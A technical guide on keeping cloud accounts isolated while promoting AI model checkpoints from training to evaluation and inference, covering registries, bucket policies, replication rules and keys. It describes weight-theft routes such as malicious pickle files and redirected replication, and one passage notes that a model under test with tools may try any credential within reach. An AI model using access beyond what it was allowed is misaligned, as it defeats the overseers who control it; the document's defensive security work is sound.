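# Moving AI checkpoints between training, evaluation and inference accounts without breaking isolation

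## Why checkpoints cross account boundaries, and what isolation has to mean

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at one point in training, together with the files needed to load it. Developers who work in the cloud commonly train a model in one account, test it in another and run it for users in a third. An account is a cloud provider's unit of separation, with its own resources and permissions (Google Cloud calls it a project, Microsoft Azure a subscription). Someone who breaks into one account should find nothing there that gives access to the others. But the trained model has to run in the evaluation and inference accounts, so its weights must cross the account boundary, and the permissions that allow the copy can remain in place long after it has finished.

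### What a checkpoint contains

Training software saves checkpoints often because hardware fails. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft publication of the US standards agency NIST, describes data centres where failures come daily and sometimes hourly, and where one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. The run can then resume from its last checkpoint. Over months the checkpoints pile up in the training account's bucket (a cloud store for files), and most are of no use outside training. These include half-trained versions, abandoned experiments, and versions from before the developer taught the model to refuse dangerous requests.

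Weights make up most of what evaluation and inference need. The rest is a few small files: a configuration that describes the model's architecture, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model reads, and sometimes Python code. A checkpoint for resuming training also holds the optimiser's state, the running statistics used to calculate the next update to the weights. This state can be larger than the weights, but a model can answer questions without it, so it doesn't need to leave the training account.

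### Why the weights have to move

Amazon Web Services advises its customers to contain security threats within a single account. It adds that keeping a data store in its own account limits how many people can reach it. Both reasons for separating accounts apply to AI developers, because training, inference and evaluation differ so much in exposure. Nobody outside the company needs to reach a training cluster, while an inference service answers requests from the internet at all hours. An evaluation account runs a model whose behaviour nobody yet knows well, and often gives it tools such as a command line.

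The stakes are also unusual because a thief who has the weights needs little else to use the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) lists only two other requirements: enough computing power to run the model, which costs very little compared with training it, and knowledge of the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

Some account outside training has to hold a copy of the weights. Running a model means doing arithmetic with its weights, and these operations, as Anthropic points out in a paper on confidential inference, need direct access to the weight values. The machines that produce the answers must therefore hold a copy. If those machines were in the training account, every user's and tester's prompts would go into the account that the separation was meant to protect. An evaluation team that only sends prompts doesn't need its own copy, and RAND observes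 that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights. But tests that fine-tune the model or read its internal activations do need the weights.

Splitting the work across accounts means an intruder can reach less from any one account, but it also puts a released checkpoint in more places. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data among the ways to steal weights, and warns that such a copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, and splitting the work makes that advice harder to follow.

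A promotion is the approved release of one checkpoint from the training account to a receiving account, which is the evaluation or inference account that gets the copy. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to give final approval before a model goes into production. In the example in AWS's *Build a cross-account MLOps workflow using the Amazon SageMaker model registry*, a data scientist registers a new model as pending, someone with the authority approves it, and an automated pipeline deploys it first for quality testing and then to production. The approval covers one model version, but the permissions that allow the transfer are broader and last longer. An administrator has to write them for the bucket, the encryption key and the catalogue entry before the first model moves, and nothing in the procedure removes them afterwards.

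### How one account lets another in

Two accounts start with no access to each other, according to AWS's *Dedicated accounts structure*. An administrator can grant access through a role, a cloud identity that a person or program takes on temporarily to use its permissions. A role has no password, and whoever takes it on receives short-lived credentials. As AWS's *IAM roles* explains, a trust policy lists who may take on the role, and a permissions policy lists what the role may do. For example, a training account might contain a role that lets a program from the evaluation account read one bucket.

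The other way to grant access across accounts is a resource policy, a rule attached to a bucket, registry entry or key that lists which identities, including those of other accounts, may use it. An identity that assumes a role in another account gives up its own permissions while using that role. With a resource policy it keeps them, so it can read from the training account and write to its own. AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM* (2025) recommends this for copying, but a thief who controls the identity can copy checkpoints out the same way.

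If a lab encrypts its checkpoints with a key held in the cloud provider's key service, a program needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the file. If the key is in another account, both the key's policy and a policy in the program's account must allow the program to use it, according to AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key* (2026).

The same double check applies to buckets. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* explains that AWS evaluates a request in each account and allows it only if both evaluations do. The receiving account's check doesn't protect against an intruder who has taken over that account, because the intruder can rewrite its policy. In an AWS example, a bucket's owner grants a second account every action on every object in the bucket. The second account's administrator then gives one user read-only access and another user none.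 Those limits hold for the two users, but the administrator still has everything the owner granted, and so does anyone who gets hold of the administrator's credentials. The receiving account can pass its access to any identity inside it, but never more than it was given. The only limit worth relying on is therefore the original grant, which the training side controls.

AWS checks permissions at the time of each request, so a policy with a wildcard (an asterisk that stands for "anything here") also covers files created after the policy.

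### The isolation property

If policies inside the receiving account offer no protection once an intruder controls it, isolation has to be defined for that situation. Isolation then means that whoever controls a receiving account gets the checkpoints released to it and nothing else from training.

Under this definition, an intruder in the inference account can still read the released checkpoints, because the account must be able to read the weights it runs, and permissions alone cannot separate its legitimate reads from an intruder's. "Nothing else" covers the other checkpoints, the training data, the code and the credentials, as well as any means of running or changing something in the training account, since an intruder could use that to reach the rest.

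Suppose a lab's model has one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, so one checkpoint takes up 2 TB. (RAND already put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes in 2024.) The lab's training bucket holds 400 checkpoints, or 800 TB, and the lab has approved 3 of them, or 6 TB, for release. If the isolation property holds, an intruder who takes over the evaluation account gets at most those 3. If the evaluation account can instead read and decrypt the whole bucket, the same break-in exposes all 400, including 397 that the lab never approved for release. The evaluation account may be equally well defended in both cases, but in the second the training side has given it access to far more checkpoints.

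A permission of this kind is a standing channel, meaning a permission or connection that stays usable between promotions without anyone making a new decision. Standing channels break the isolation property. Labs have a reason to leave them open, because otherwise an automated pipeline would have to wait for an administrator before every copy. A standing channel that reaches only the 3 released checkpoints gives an intruder nothing extra on the day somebody sets it up. But if the policy contains a wildcard, the receiving account can immediately read a fourth file saved under the same path, whether or not anyone has approved it.

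### Three kinds of intruder

The most familiar intruder is a person with a foothold, such as a stolen credential, an unpatched server, or a job at the company. These intruders differ enormously in skill, which is usually described using RAND's five security levels. Each level is defined by the attacks a system can probably withstand: those by amateurs at SL1, by opportunistic professionals at SL2, by crime syndicates and insiders at SL3, most standard operations by leading state hackers at SL4, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and the later SL5 standard is named after that level.

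Code hidden in a model file can do the same without anyone logging in. The risk is clearest with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects and for years the usual way to save a model. A pickle file is a small program that Python runs to rebuild the saved object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of its instructions import a function by name, while others call it with arguments stored in the file. This has legitimate uses, such as calling a function that reads the weights back into memory. But an attacker can name the function that runs operating-system commands, and the commands run as soon as somebody loads the file. Researchers found malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, that stole credentials or opened a connection through which the attacker could type commands. In an evaluation account, the stolen credentials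 would belong to the role that loads checkpoints, which is the role most likely to have access to the training bucket.

The safetensors format removes this route. A safetensors file consists of a short header that describes the arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, and it contains no instructions to run. By 2026 it was the default format on Hugging Face's hub, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Older files remain, though. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least a thousand downloads a month contained pickle models in March 2025, often next to a safetensors copy of the same model. Those repositories are public, so the figure is weak evidence of what a frontier lab keeps in its own buckets.

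Labs that still have pickle files can load them in a restricted mode. PyTorch, the main software library for building models, has a "weights-only" loader that permits a short list of functions and blocks the rest. Until version 2.6.0, a flaw let a crafted file run commands even in this mode, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The loader also blocks some legitimate models because they need functions that aren't on the list. In a sample of 1,426 repositories that offered only pickle, Kellas and colleagues found 219 with at least one model that the loader would block. Some library maintainers respond by turning the protection off.

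Loading a safetensors checkpoint can still run untrusted code, because Python files may travel beside the weights. A model with an unusual architecture needs code to describe it, and common loading software will run that code, with all the permissions of the loading program, if the user sets an option to trust it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined around 45,000 public repositories with such code in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. A lab can prevent this by keeping the architecture code in its own reviewed software and letting only data files cross between accounts. The same rule would have to cover files sent back from evaluation, since a training job that loaded them would otherwise run any code an intruder had added.

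The third intruder is the model under test. A model that only returns text can do little by itself, but evaluators often connect it to a command line, a web browser or a programming environment to test what it can do. It can then send requests to the cloud platform like any other program. For this reason, Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among a data centre's insiders. Even without intending theft, a model that pursues its assigned task too persistently may try any credential within reach. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI, covered in the discussion of package caches, is a real example.

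A cloud platform allows or denies a request based on the identity behind it. Requests from an engineer's stolen session, a malicious file and a model that oversteps its task can all come from the same role, and they will all get the same access to the training bucket.

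## Model registries: what they share, and which side holds the permission

Developers usually promote a model through a model registry, a catalogue that records where each model version's files are and whether somebody has approved it. Most registry entries contain only the address of the weights, so an account that can see an entry needs several more permissions to run the model. Each of those permissions may cover far more than the approved model. The lab must also decide whether the training side or the receiving side holds the permission to move the files.

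### What an entry contains

In Amazon SageMaker, AWS's service for training and running models, a developer registers a model by creating a new version in a group. The sample in AWS's *Register a Model Version* gives the version a description, an approval status of "pending", the address of a file in a bucket, and the address of a container image (a package with the program that loads the model and answers requests). The weights stay where the training job saved them.

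An approval therefore applies to two addresses, one for the image and one for the model file, and the contents of either can change later. The sample for registering a model across accounts identifies its image by the tag "latest", which moves to each new image uploaded under it. The file address ends in model.tar.gz and has no checksum. If somebody replaces the file, the registry still lists the version as approved.

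An administrator can lock a registry entry. In an example from AWS's *Automatically register SageMaker AI models with SageMaker Model Registry*, a rule blocks updates to any version with a "locked" tag. But the lock covers only the entry. The bucket that holds the weights has its own policy, and an intruder who can write to the bucket can replace the weights behind a locked entry.

### Four grants in SageMaker

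An account needs access to the registry entry, the weight files, the container image and the decryption key to run another account's model. AWS publishes sample policies for two situations. *Register a Model Version* covers a training account that adds a version to a group owned by a separate registry account. *Deploy a Model from the Registry with Python* covers an account that deploys a version that a different account created.

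| What the policy covers | Registering sample | Deploying sample |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | Training account may create versions in the registry account's group | Deploying account may list, read, update and deploy every version in the group |
| Weight files | Registry account may read every file in the training bucket | Deploying account may take any action on every file in the bucket |
| Container image | Registry account may fetch images from the repository | Deploying account may take any action on the repository |
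| Decryption key | Registry account may decrypt, and create new data keys | Deploying account may do the same |

In the registering sample, the training account writes the model's entry into the registry account, as in a push. The weights stay in the training bucket, and the registry account gets standing permission to pull any file there. In the example lab, that permission would cover all 400 checkpoints.

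The deploying sample grants even broader access. It would let an intruder in the deploying account read, replace or delete every file in the bucket. The intruder could also upload an altered image, which would run in the training account if training jobs use images from the same repository. The permission to update versions includes changing their approval status, so the deploying account could approve a pending model itself.

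AWS wrote these samples around small tutorial models, such as one that classifies irises, and there is no evidence that a frontier lab uses them unchanged. A lab that starts from them has to narrow the permissions itself. A deploying account needs permission only to read and deploy one model version, read one file, fetch one image and decrypt.

A SageMaker training job that specifies no key uses a default storage key, which AWS does not let customers share with another account. The lab therefore has to create its own key, specify it in the job, and grant the other account access to it. That grant also covers anything else the lab encrypted with the same key.

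### Discovering a model and using it

SageMaker also offers a much smaller grant. AWS's *Cross-account discoverability* distinguishes discoverability, which lets another account see a group of models, from accessibility, which lets it use them. The sample policy in AWS's *Set up discoverability* (2026) lets the other account describe the group, list its versions and describe a version, but gives no access to the files, the image or the key. For anything more, AWS's *Accessibility* refers back to the grants for registering and deploying.

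An intruder with discovery rights gets no weights, but can read the description of a version, which includes the addresses of its files. The sample covers every version in the group, approved or not. If a lab feeds its registry automatically from MLflow, an open-source tool for recording training experiments, the entry also shows the model's parameters, its training metrics and the location of the training data, according to AWS's guidance on that feature, reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Govern models with MLflow and Amazon SageMaker AI Model Registry sync*. A separate group for approved versions would hide the rest.

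The decision to share may not involve a security team. AWS's *Share model group in Studio* describes a "Share" button in the interface data scientists use. A user whose role has the right permissions can enter another account's number and choose a level of access. The button shares only the registry entry, so access to the weights still depends on the bucket and the key.

### Google, Azure and MLflow

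Google Cloud's Vertex AI copies the model, so the destination project gets its own files. The receiving side holds the permission to copy. In the default procedure in Google Cloud's *Copy a model in Vertex AI Model Registry*, an administrator of the source project grants a role to the destination's service agent, an identity that Google manages for the customer. The role applies to the whole source project, and the procedure includes no step to remove it after the copy. A lab can instead use its own service account with a custom role that only permits exporting models, but the grant still covers every model registered in the project. Google has since renamed the service, and *Copy a model in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Model Registry* gives the same steps under the new name.

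Azure Machine Learning keeps the registry outside the workspaces where people train and deploy models. In Microsoft's description, a team publishes a good candidate to the registry, and other workspaces, possibly in another subscription, deploy it from there. The registry has its own storage accounts, according to Microsoft's *Manage Azure Machine Learning registries*, so a receiver needs no access to the training workspace. This separation helps because even a workspace's read-only role lets users view the credentials for its data stores, according to Microsoft's list of roles. However, the built-in role for registry users lets them read, write and delete the registry's contents. An evaluation account with that role could delete or replace the models that the inference account runs, so receivers should have read access only.

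In MLflow's own registry, a version records a source path. Programs can request a model by an alias, a movable name such as "champion". MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* explains that if someone moves the alias to another version, the next load gets that version without any change to the production code. So anyone who can move the alias chooses which model the inference account runs. A lab can avoid this by loading a fixed version number. The hosted registry from Databricks, the company that created MLflow, copies each registered model into storage it manages, so a later change to the original file doesn't affect the copy.

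For mature production systems, MLflow's documentation instead recommends moving the training code between environments and retraining the model in each one, so that no weights have to cross. For a frontier model, this would mean repeating a very expensive training run, and evaluators would be testing a different model from the one users got. In its case for copying, Google notes that training isn't deterministic, so the same data is unlikely to produce an identical model twice.

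### AWS's push and pull patterns

In a push, the training side sends the checkpoint, and in a pull, the receiving side fetches it. AWS's *Patterns for multi-account, hub-and-spoke Amazon SageMaker model registry* describes both for "spoke" accounts, where data scientists train models, and one "hub" account, which has the central registry. The hub can also store and deploy the model files, which makes it a receiving account.

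The push has four steps:

1. A program in the training account reads the model file from the training bucket.
2. The program writes a copy to the hub's bucket, as the hub's bucket policy allows.
3. It takes on a role in the hub account.
4. Using that role, it creates an entry in the hub's registry with the image address, the new file address and an approval status.

AWS calls this the simplest pattern to set up and operate. The sample program takes the approval status as an input, so the training side can register a model as already approved unless the hub has a rule against it. If the hub also deploys approved models automatically, a model could reach production before anyone in the receiving account has looked at it.

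The pull starts in the training account as well, but the hub does the copying:

1. A data scientist registers a model in the training account's own registry.
2. SageMaker emits an event that describes the change.
3. A rule in the training account forwards the event to the hub. The lab can restrict the rule to approved versions in one group.
4. The event starts a program in the hub account, which reads the training account's entry and copies it into the central registry.
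5. If the hub is going to store or deploy the model, a role in the hub account also reads the weight file from the training bucket.

The lab can in principle drop the hub's permission to read the training account's registry because, as AWS points out, the event already contains the entry's details. The hub still needs permission to read the file.

The filter in step 3 determines which events start a copy. It does not limit what the hub's role can read, so it is not a security control. An intruder who controls that role can request any file the bucket policy covers, without waiting for an event.

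### The sample bucket policy

For the push, AWS provides a policy to attach to the hub's bucket. The policy is labelled "S3CrossAccountRead", but it allows a role in the training account to both read and write any file in the bucket whose path ends in model.tar.gz, which in this design means every model file.

The policy is narrower than the registering and deploying samples in that it names a single role, while they name a whole account. But AWS expects several training accounts to share one hub. If each account gets the same policy, a role in any one of them can read and replace all the others' models. An intruder in a lightly guarded account for small experiments could then read the lab's best model from the central bucket.

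To make the copy, the program reads from its own bucket and writes to the hub's, so it doesn't need to read from the hub. Under AWS's more recent guidance for a similar copy, discussed below, the development account has permission to write and list files but not to read them.

Removing the read permission leaves the write permission, which is more dangerous. In Amazon's storage service, writing a file under an existing name replaces the file that readers get when they request that name. AWS recommends putting a unique build number in each file name and switching on versioning, which keeps earlier contents. Unique names prevent accidental overwrites, but an intruder can deliberately reuse an existing name. Versioning lets the lab restore the original once someone notices the change. Until then, an inference machine that restarts and requests the file by name will load the intruder's weights,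 even if someone approved that registry entry weeks earlier.

A safer policy would let each training account write only to its own folder and refuse any write to a name already in use.

### AWS's guidance of September 2026

AWS published the second part of its guidance in September 2026, with two layouts for labs that use MLflow. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Govern models with MLflow and Amazon SageMaker AI Model Registry sync* reproduces this part too.

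In the central layout, all development accounts share one MLflow service in the hub account and store their models in its bucket. Each development account gets permission to list, read and write files in that bucket. Without that permission, saving a model fails before registration begins. Models are saved before they are approved, so the bucket holds unapproved candidates from every team, and the policy as described lets each team's account read them all.

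AWS recommends the hybrid layout to regulated organisations that don't want data scientists writing to the hub. A data scientist registers a model inside the development account, and a "model owner" there approves it. The approval starts a program that copies the files to a bucket in the hub, changes the model's registry entry to point to the copy, and records where the model came from. A governance officer in the hub then checks the model and gives a second approval.

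The guidance's table comparing the layouts lists "No one. Only approved copies" under "Who writes to the hub" for the hybrid layout, but the permissions don't enforce this. The copying program runs under the development account's role, which can write to the hub's bucket and create entries in its registry. An intruder with that role can therefore write an unapproved model directly to the hub. The governance officer might catch it, but in the layout as described, an engineer deploys the model from the development account after the local approval. A lab that wants the officer's decision to protect users has to make deployment wait for it.

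Approval also needs a tighter rule than the one in the guidance's sample. That rule is meant to stop data scientists from promoting their own models, but it only blocks them from setting a model's lifecycle stage to "production". SageMaker stores approval status in a separate field, and the deployment pipeline starts when that field changes to "approved". A role that is otherwise allowed to update entries could therefore approve a model and start its deployment without setting the stage.

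### Secrecy and integrity

The lab wants to keep unreleased weights out of the receiving accounts and unreviewed models out of production, but push and pull each put one of these aims at risk. Pull prevents training from writing into production but gives the receiving accounts standing read access to training. Push removes that read access, but it gives training standing write access to production.

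Researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit that did security research for the US Air Force, worked out formal rules for both aims in the 1970s. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula dealt with secrecy. In their model, every program and file has a secrecy level, and information can flow only towards greater secrecy. A program may not read a file above its own level. It also may not write to a file below its level, because it could copy secrets to where less trusted programs can read them.

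Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect integrity, meaning how far the data can be trusted. A program may not read data of lower integrity than its own, since bad input could corrupt it, and it may not write to data of higher integrity. Information can therefore flow only from more trusted levels to less trusted ones.

AWS's patterns treat the training account as a place for experiments. It holds the most secrets, but its output is unreviewed, so it is high in secrecy and low in integrity. Production is the opposite. Whether training pushes the weights or production pulls them, promotion moves them from high secrecy to low, which breaks Bell and LaPadula's rules, and from low integrity to high, which breaks Biba's. If the lab applied both sets of rules strictly, information could move only from production to training, and the lab could never release a model.

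Promotion therefore has to be a deliberate exception. Bell and LaPadula allowed exceptions for what they called a trusted subject, a program that may write to a lower level because somebody has established that it won't leak secrets. In a promotion, that program should be able to move the approved checkpoint and nothing else.

Push and pull place the exception to isolation on different sides. With a pull, a program in the receiving account chooses what to read. An intruder who takes over that account can choose too, but nothing enters production until a program there fetches it. With a push, a program in the training account chooses what to send. An intruder in evaluation has no permission to request another checkpoint, but an intruder in training can send anything to production.

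The integrity labels don't fit every lab. At a frontier developer, the training account may be the best guarded, while the evaluation account runs an unfamiliar model with access to tools. If training ranks higher in integrity as well as secrecy, Biba's rules permit weights to flow from training to evaluation, and the only objection is secrecy. That favours a push to evaluation, where a leak of unreleased weights would do more harm than a corrupted test. The case for a pull is stronger at the inference account, because a corrupted model there would reach users.

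### The release account

To avoid connecting training directly to the receiving accounts, a lab can put a separate release account between them to hold approved checkpoints. Training can write to this account and the receiving accounts can read from it, but neither side has permissions in the other.

AWS describes a similar design in its guidance on governing models across accounts. A shared services account can store the model files and container images beside a central registry. The lab approves a version for testing, deploys it to a test account, checks the results, and then approves it for production. But data scientists also get access to the model files in the shared account.

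If the training account can write directly to the folder that receivers read, an intruder in that account can still replace an approved model, and the release account only changes where that happens. Uploads should therefore go to a holding area that receivers can't read. A program in the release account then checks the approval and moves the file to the receivers' folder, which the training account can't write to. The program uses a role that neither side can assume. It is the exception that Bell and LaPadula's rules require, and it is small enough for somebody to review.

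The extra storage is the smallest drawback. In the example lab, a second copy of the 3 approved checkpoints takes up 6 TB, less than 1% of the 800 TB already in the training bucket. Each promotion takes longer because the lab has to copy 2 TB twice, and someone has to run another account with its own keys, policies and logs. In AWS's comparison, the hybrid layout, which also keeps a separate copy in the hub, is the most expensive to operate.

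The release account is also an attractive target. It contains only the lab's finished models, and RAND's warning about additional copies applies to it. An intruder who takes over its releasing program can send altered weights to every receiver at once. The account needs few users and no other workloads, so it is easier to defend than an evaluation account, but a lab that can't give its defense enough attention may be safer with a narrow push.

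### What an intruder can reach in the example lab

The table compares the layouts for the example lab, assuming that the evaluation account is entitled to all 3 of the approved checkpoints.

| Layout | Checkpoints an intruder in evaluation can read | What an intruder in training can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pull from the whole bucket | 400 | Any checkpoint before evaluation fetches it, but no copy already in evaluation |
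| Pull of approved files only | 3 | The 3 approved files before evaluation fetches them, but no copy already in evaluation |
| Push | 3 | Delivered copies, if the role can overwrite them, and anything else it can write to |
| Release account | 3 | New candidates in the holding area, but no approved copy |

The count for a limited pull stays at 3 only if the policy names each approved file or covers a folder that contains nothing else. A wildcard over the training folder brings the count back to 400. The protection for copies already in evaluation is also lost if the evaluation account loads its models directly from the training bucket, as AWS's deployment sample allows, because a replaced file then takes effect at the next load.

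None of the layouts stops an intruder in the training account from reading all 400 checkpoints, which are stored there, or from altering a model before it is approved. Evaluation might detect the change, but if a reviewer approves the corrupted checkpoint, a release account will still deliver it.

### Limiting the time

A lab can also limit how long a permission lasts. If it promotes one checkpoint a month and opens access for an hour each time, access is open for 12 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.14% of the time. Copying a 2 TB checkpoint within that hour requires a sustained transfer rate of about 4.4 gigabits per second.

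How much short windows help depends on how long an intruder keeps access. If a window opens every 730 hours, an intruder who arrives at a random moment and keeps access for one day has about a 3% chance of being there during a window. The chance rises to 23% for a week and nearly 99% for 30 days. Short windows therefore work well against a stolen credential that soon expires, but poorly against an intruder who can wait for the next promotion.

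Limiting which files a grant covers does more than limiting how long it lasts. A policy that covers only the approved checkpoints protects the others at all times. The two limits work best together, because people make mistakes when they write policies. An accidental wildcard that could go unnoticed for years in a permanent grant stops working when a one-hour grant expires.

Cloud role credentials may expire after an hour, but they don't provide this protection, because whoever controls the identity can request new ones as long as the trust policy allows it. The lab has to end the underlying permission, for instance by putting an expiry date in the bucket policy. The program that writes that date can also grant access to the bucket at any time, so it has to run on the training side, under a role that no receiving account can assume.

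## Replication rules and encryption keys

A lab can copy checkpoints between accounts without writing its own program by using a replication rule, a setting on the large cloud platforms that automatically copies matching files from one storage bucket to another. The rule belongs to the training side, so the receiving account needs no permission to read the training bucket. But the rule copies every new matching file without anyone approving the individual copy, so its safety depends on which files match and who can change the rule.

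### How a file crosses accounts in Amazon S3

In S3, Amazon's storage service, the setup takes work on both sides. AWS's *Configuring replication for buckets in different accounts* and AWS's *Setting up permissions for live replication* describe these steps:

1. **Versioning.** Administrators switch on versioning for both buckets.
2. **The role.** An administrator in the training account creates a role for S3 to use. Its trust policy lists only the S3 service, so no person or customer program can take the role on. Its permissions policy lets S3 read the training bucket and write copies to the destination.
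3. **The rule.** The administrator adds a rule to the training bucket, with a filter that selects files by the start of their names (a prefix), by tags, or by both. The rule starts working as soon as the administrator saves it.
4. **The destination's policy.** An administrator in the receiving account adds a bucket policy that lets the training account's role deliver files and deletions.
5. **The owner.** By default the training account still owns each copy, even though the copy is in another account's bucket. An extra setting transfers ownership to the receiving account, which can then control access to the file.
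6. **The keys.** S3 skips files encrypted with a key from AWS's key service unless the rule explicitly includes them. The role then needs permission to decrypt with the training key and to encrypt with the key for the copies. If the receiving account owns the second key, it has to grant that permission.

An intruder's options depend on which account they control.

| Part of the setup | Intruder in the receiving account | Intruder in the training account |
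|---|---|---|
| Rule and filter | No access | Can widen, redirect or add rules |
| Role used by S3 | Cannot take it on | Can change its permissions and its trust policy |
| Destination's bucket policy | Can rewrite it, which can stop deliveries | Can deliver whatever it allows |
| Delivered copies | Can read and delete them | Can replace them by changing the originals |
| Training key | No access | Can decrypt with it |
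| Key for the copies | Can decrypt with it or disable it | Can encrypt with it |

The table applies when an intruder has full control of one account and the copies are encrypted with a separate key. An intruder in the receiving account can stop deliveries but can't request a file, so they get only what the replication rule delivers. The isolation property holds if the rule's filter selects only approved checkpoints.

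The training side is more exposed. Anyone there who can save a file under the filter's prefix can deliver it to the receiving account, even if the registry doesn't list it as approved. With an optional speed guarantee, S3 copies 99.99% of files within 15 minutes, which leaves little time to catch a bad one. Only the program that promotes checkpoints should be able to write to that prefix. AWS's sample policy for the destination also lets the replication role write anywhere in the bucket. If the bucket holds other files, such as evaluation results, the lab should limit the role to one prefix.

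### Filters that match too much

A replication rule with an empty filter copies every new file in the bucket. An administrator who starts from AWS's examples may well end up with such a rule, because the minimal rule in *Replication configuration file elements* and the sample in *How can I set up cross-account replication across my Amazon S3 buckets* both have an empty prefix.

If the example lab had added such a rule before it saved its first checkpoint, the evaluation account would now hold copies of all 400 checkpoints, or 800 TB. With a filter on a folder of approved checkpoints, it would hold copies of only 3, or 6 TB.

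The empty filter is worse than a wildcard in a read policy, although the wildcard would also expose 400 checkpoints. An intruder using the wildcard still has to fetch 800 TB from the training bucket, and the lab can withdraw the permission before they finish, but with the empty filter S3 has already copied the files into the account the intruder controls. Correcting the filter stops new copies but leaves the old ones in place. Deleting the originals doesn't remove the copies either, because S3 does not replicate the deletion of a specific file version, which AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* presents as protection against malicious deletion. Someone has to delete the 397 unapproved copies from within the receiving account. The mistake should at least be visible on the storage bill, which would include 794 TB of unplanned data.

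A prefix can also match more files than intended. S3 compares the prefix with the first characters of the file's name, so in AWS's example a rule for "star" also applies to "starship-x". A lab that filters on "release" would also copy everything in a folder called "release-candidates". Ending the prefix with a slash, as in "release/", prevents this.

When a replication rule filters on an "approved" tag, S3 checks only the tags that a file has when it is saved. S3 won't copy a checkpoint that a reviewer tags a week later, but it will copy an unreviewed one if the training job adds the tag when it saves the file. To replicate only reviewed checkpoints, it works better to have the promotion program copy approved checkpoints into the release folder, because S3 treats each copy as a new file and replicates it.

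The lab can also use the role to limit which files S3 can replicate. AWS's basic sample lets the role read every file in the training bucket, whatever the filter selects. AWS's *Replicating encrypted objects (SSE-S3, SSE-KMS, DSSE-KMS, SSE-C)* includes a stricter sample that restricts both reading and decryption to one prefix. With that role, S3 would replicate only the 3 approved checkpoints even if the filter were empty, because it could not read the others. If the lab uses S3 Bucket Keys to reduce requests to the key service, the decryption permission applies to the whole bucket and the prefix limits only reading.

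Keeping approved checkpoints in a bucket of their own is simpler still. An empty filter on that bucket can't match anything else.

### Backfill of old checkpoints

Live replication copies only files added to the bucket after the rule is created. If the example lab added a rule with an empty filter after its 300th checkpoint, the evaluation account would receive only the next 100.

A separate feature, Batch Replication, also copies the older files, including those that S3 has already sent to another destination. In *Copy data from an S3 bucket to another account and Region*, Bagali, Lakshmikanth and colleagues use it to copy a bucket's contents to another account. In the example lab, a Batch Replication job with the same empty filter would bring the evaluation account's total to 400.

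Starting a backfill requires a permission on the source bucket, as AWS's *Configuring IAM policies for Batch Replication* shows, so an intruder in the receiving account can't start one. An administrator might accidentally copy too much, for instance by running the job on everything the rule matches when evaluators asked for one older model. A lab that doesn't need backfills can withhold the permission. It can also leave the batch service out of the trust policy of every role that reads the training bucket.

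### Rules that point back to training

AWS's *Create one-way replication rules for your Multi-Region Access Point* recommends one-way replication if users only read the copies, and two-way if they upload or change files at the destination. The training team wants the evaluators' results, so a lab might choose two-way replication for convenience.

As AWS explains, two-way replication uses two rules, and the second copies files from the destination bucket back to the source. That rule is in the receiving account, so an intruder there can control it. If they save a file in the destination bucket under the name of a training checkpoint, S3 will copy it back and make it the current version in the training bucket. The next training job that resumes from that name loads the intruder's weights. If the file is a pickle, it can also run the intruder's code in the training account. Results should go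 to a separate bucket that no training job loads models from.

Replica modification sync also sends data back to the original, but only changes to the copy's tags, access lists and lock settings, according to AWS's *Replicating metadata changes with replica modification sync*. If a policy in the training account grants access by tag, an intruder in the evaluation account could change who can read the original by changing the copy's tags.

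### Rules that point somewhere else

An intruder in the training account can use replication to steal weights without downloading them. They change a rule's destination to a bucket of their own, and S3 sends the files there. They own that bucket and its key, so they can configure both to accept the copies.

To replicate data to a new destination, an attacker needs permission to edit replication settings and to assign a role to S3. The role's own policy must also allow the new destination. AWS's sample policy for people who create replication rules includes permission to edit such roles, so a single stolen credential could be enough.

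A thief who redirected the existing replication rule would interrupt deliveries to evaluation, and somebody would probably notice. They could avoid that interruption by adding a second rule, since a bucket can have up to 1,000 rules. Either way, the thief would get only new checkpoints unless they could also start a backfill of existing ones.

The security company Elastic publishes a detection rule for this attack, *AWS S3 Bucket Replicated to Another Account*, which raises an alert when someone creates or changes a replication setting that sends data to a different account. A lab's legitimate replication rule will trigger it too, but these settings should change so rarely that someone can check every alert. To prevent the attack, a lab could use the organisation-wide policies in AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters*, which restrict an organisation's identities to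 resources it trusts. The lab should first test whether these policies block replication, because S3 makes the copy later, under a different identity from the one that edited the replication rule.

### Google Cloud: replication and perimeters

Google Cloud's replication has much the same risks. *Use cross-bucket replication* describes a transfer service that copies new and updated files, using an identity that can read both buckets and write to the destination. The prefix filter is an optional checkbox in the console. Existing files need a separate one-time transfer, and deleting an original leaves the copy in place. The lab can also set the service never to overwrite a file at the destination, so that an intruder in the training account could use replication to add new files but not to replace an approved model.

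VPC Service Controls add a check on top of bucket permissions. An organisation draws a perimeter around a group of projects, and Google blocks requests to its cloud services that cross the perimeter unless a rule or bridge allows them.

A perimeter bridge connects projects in two perimeters and gives each side equal access, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing across perimeters with bridges*. If a lab builds one so that training can deliver checkpoints to evaluation, evaluation can also send requests to training. Only ordinary permissions can block those requests, and Google recommends using them to control the direction of access. A project can't reach a third project through the one it is bridged to. In its example, Google therefore bridges to a "sink" project and leaves the project that holds private data unconnected. A lab could keep its approved checkpoints in a sink project like this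 one.

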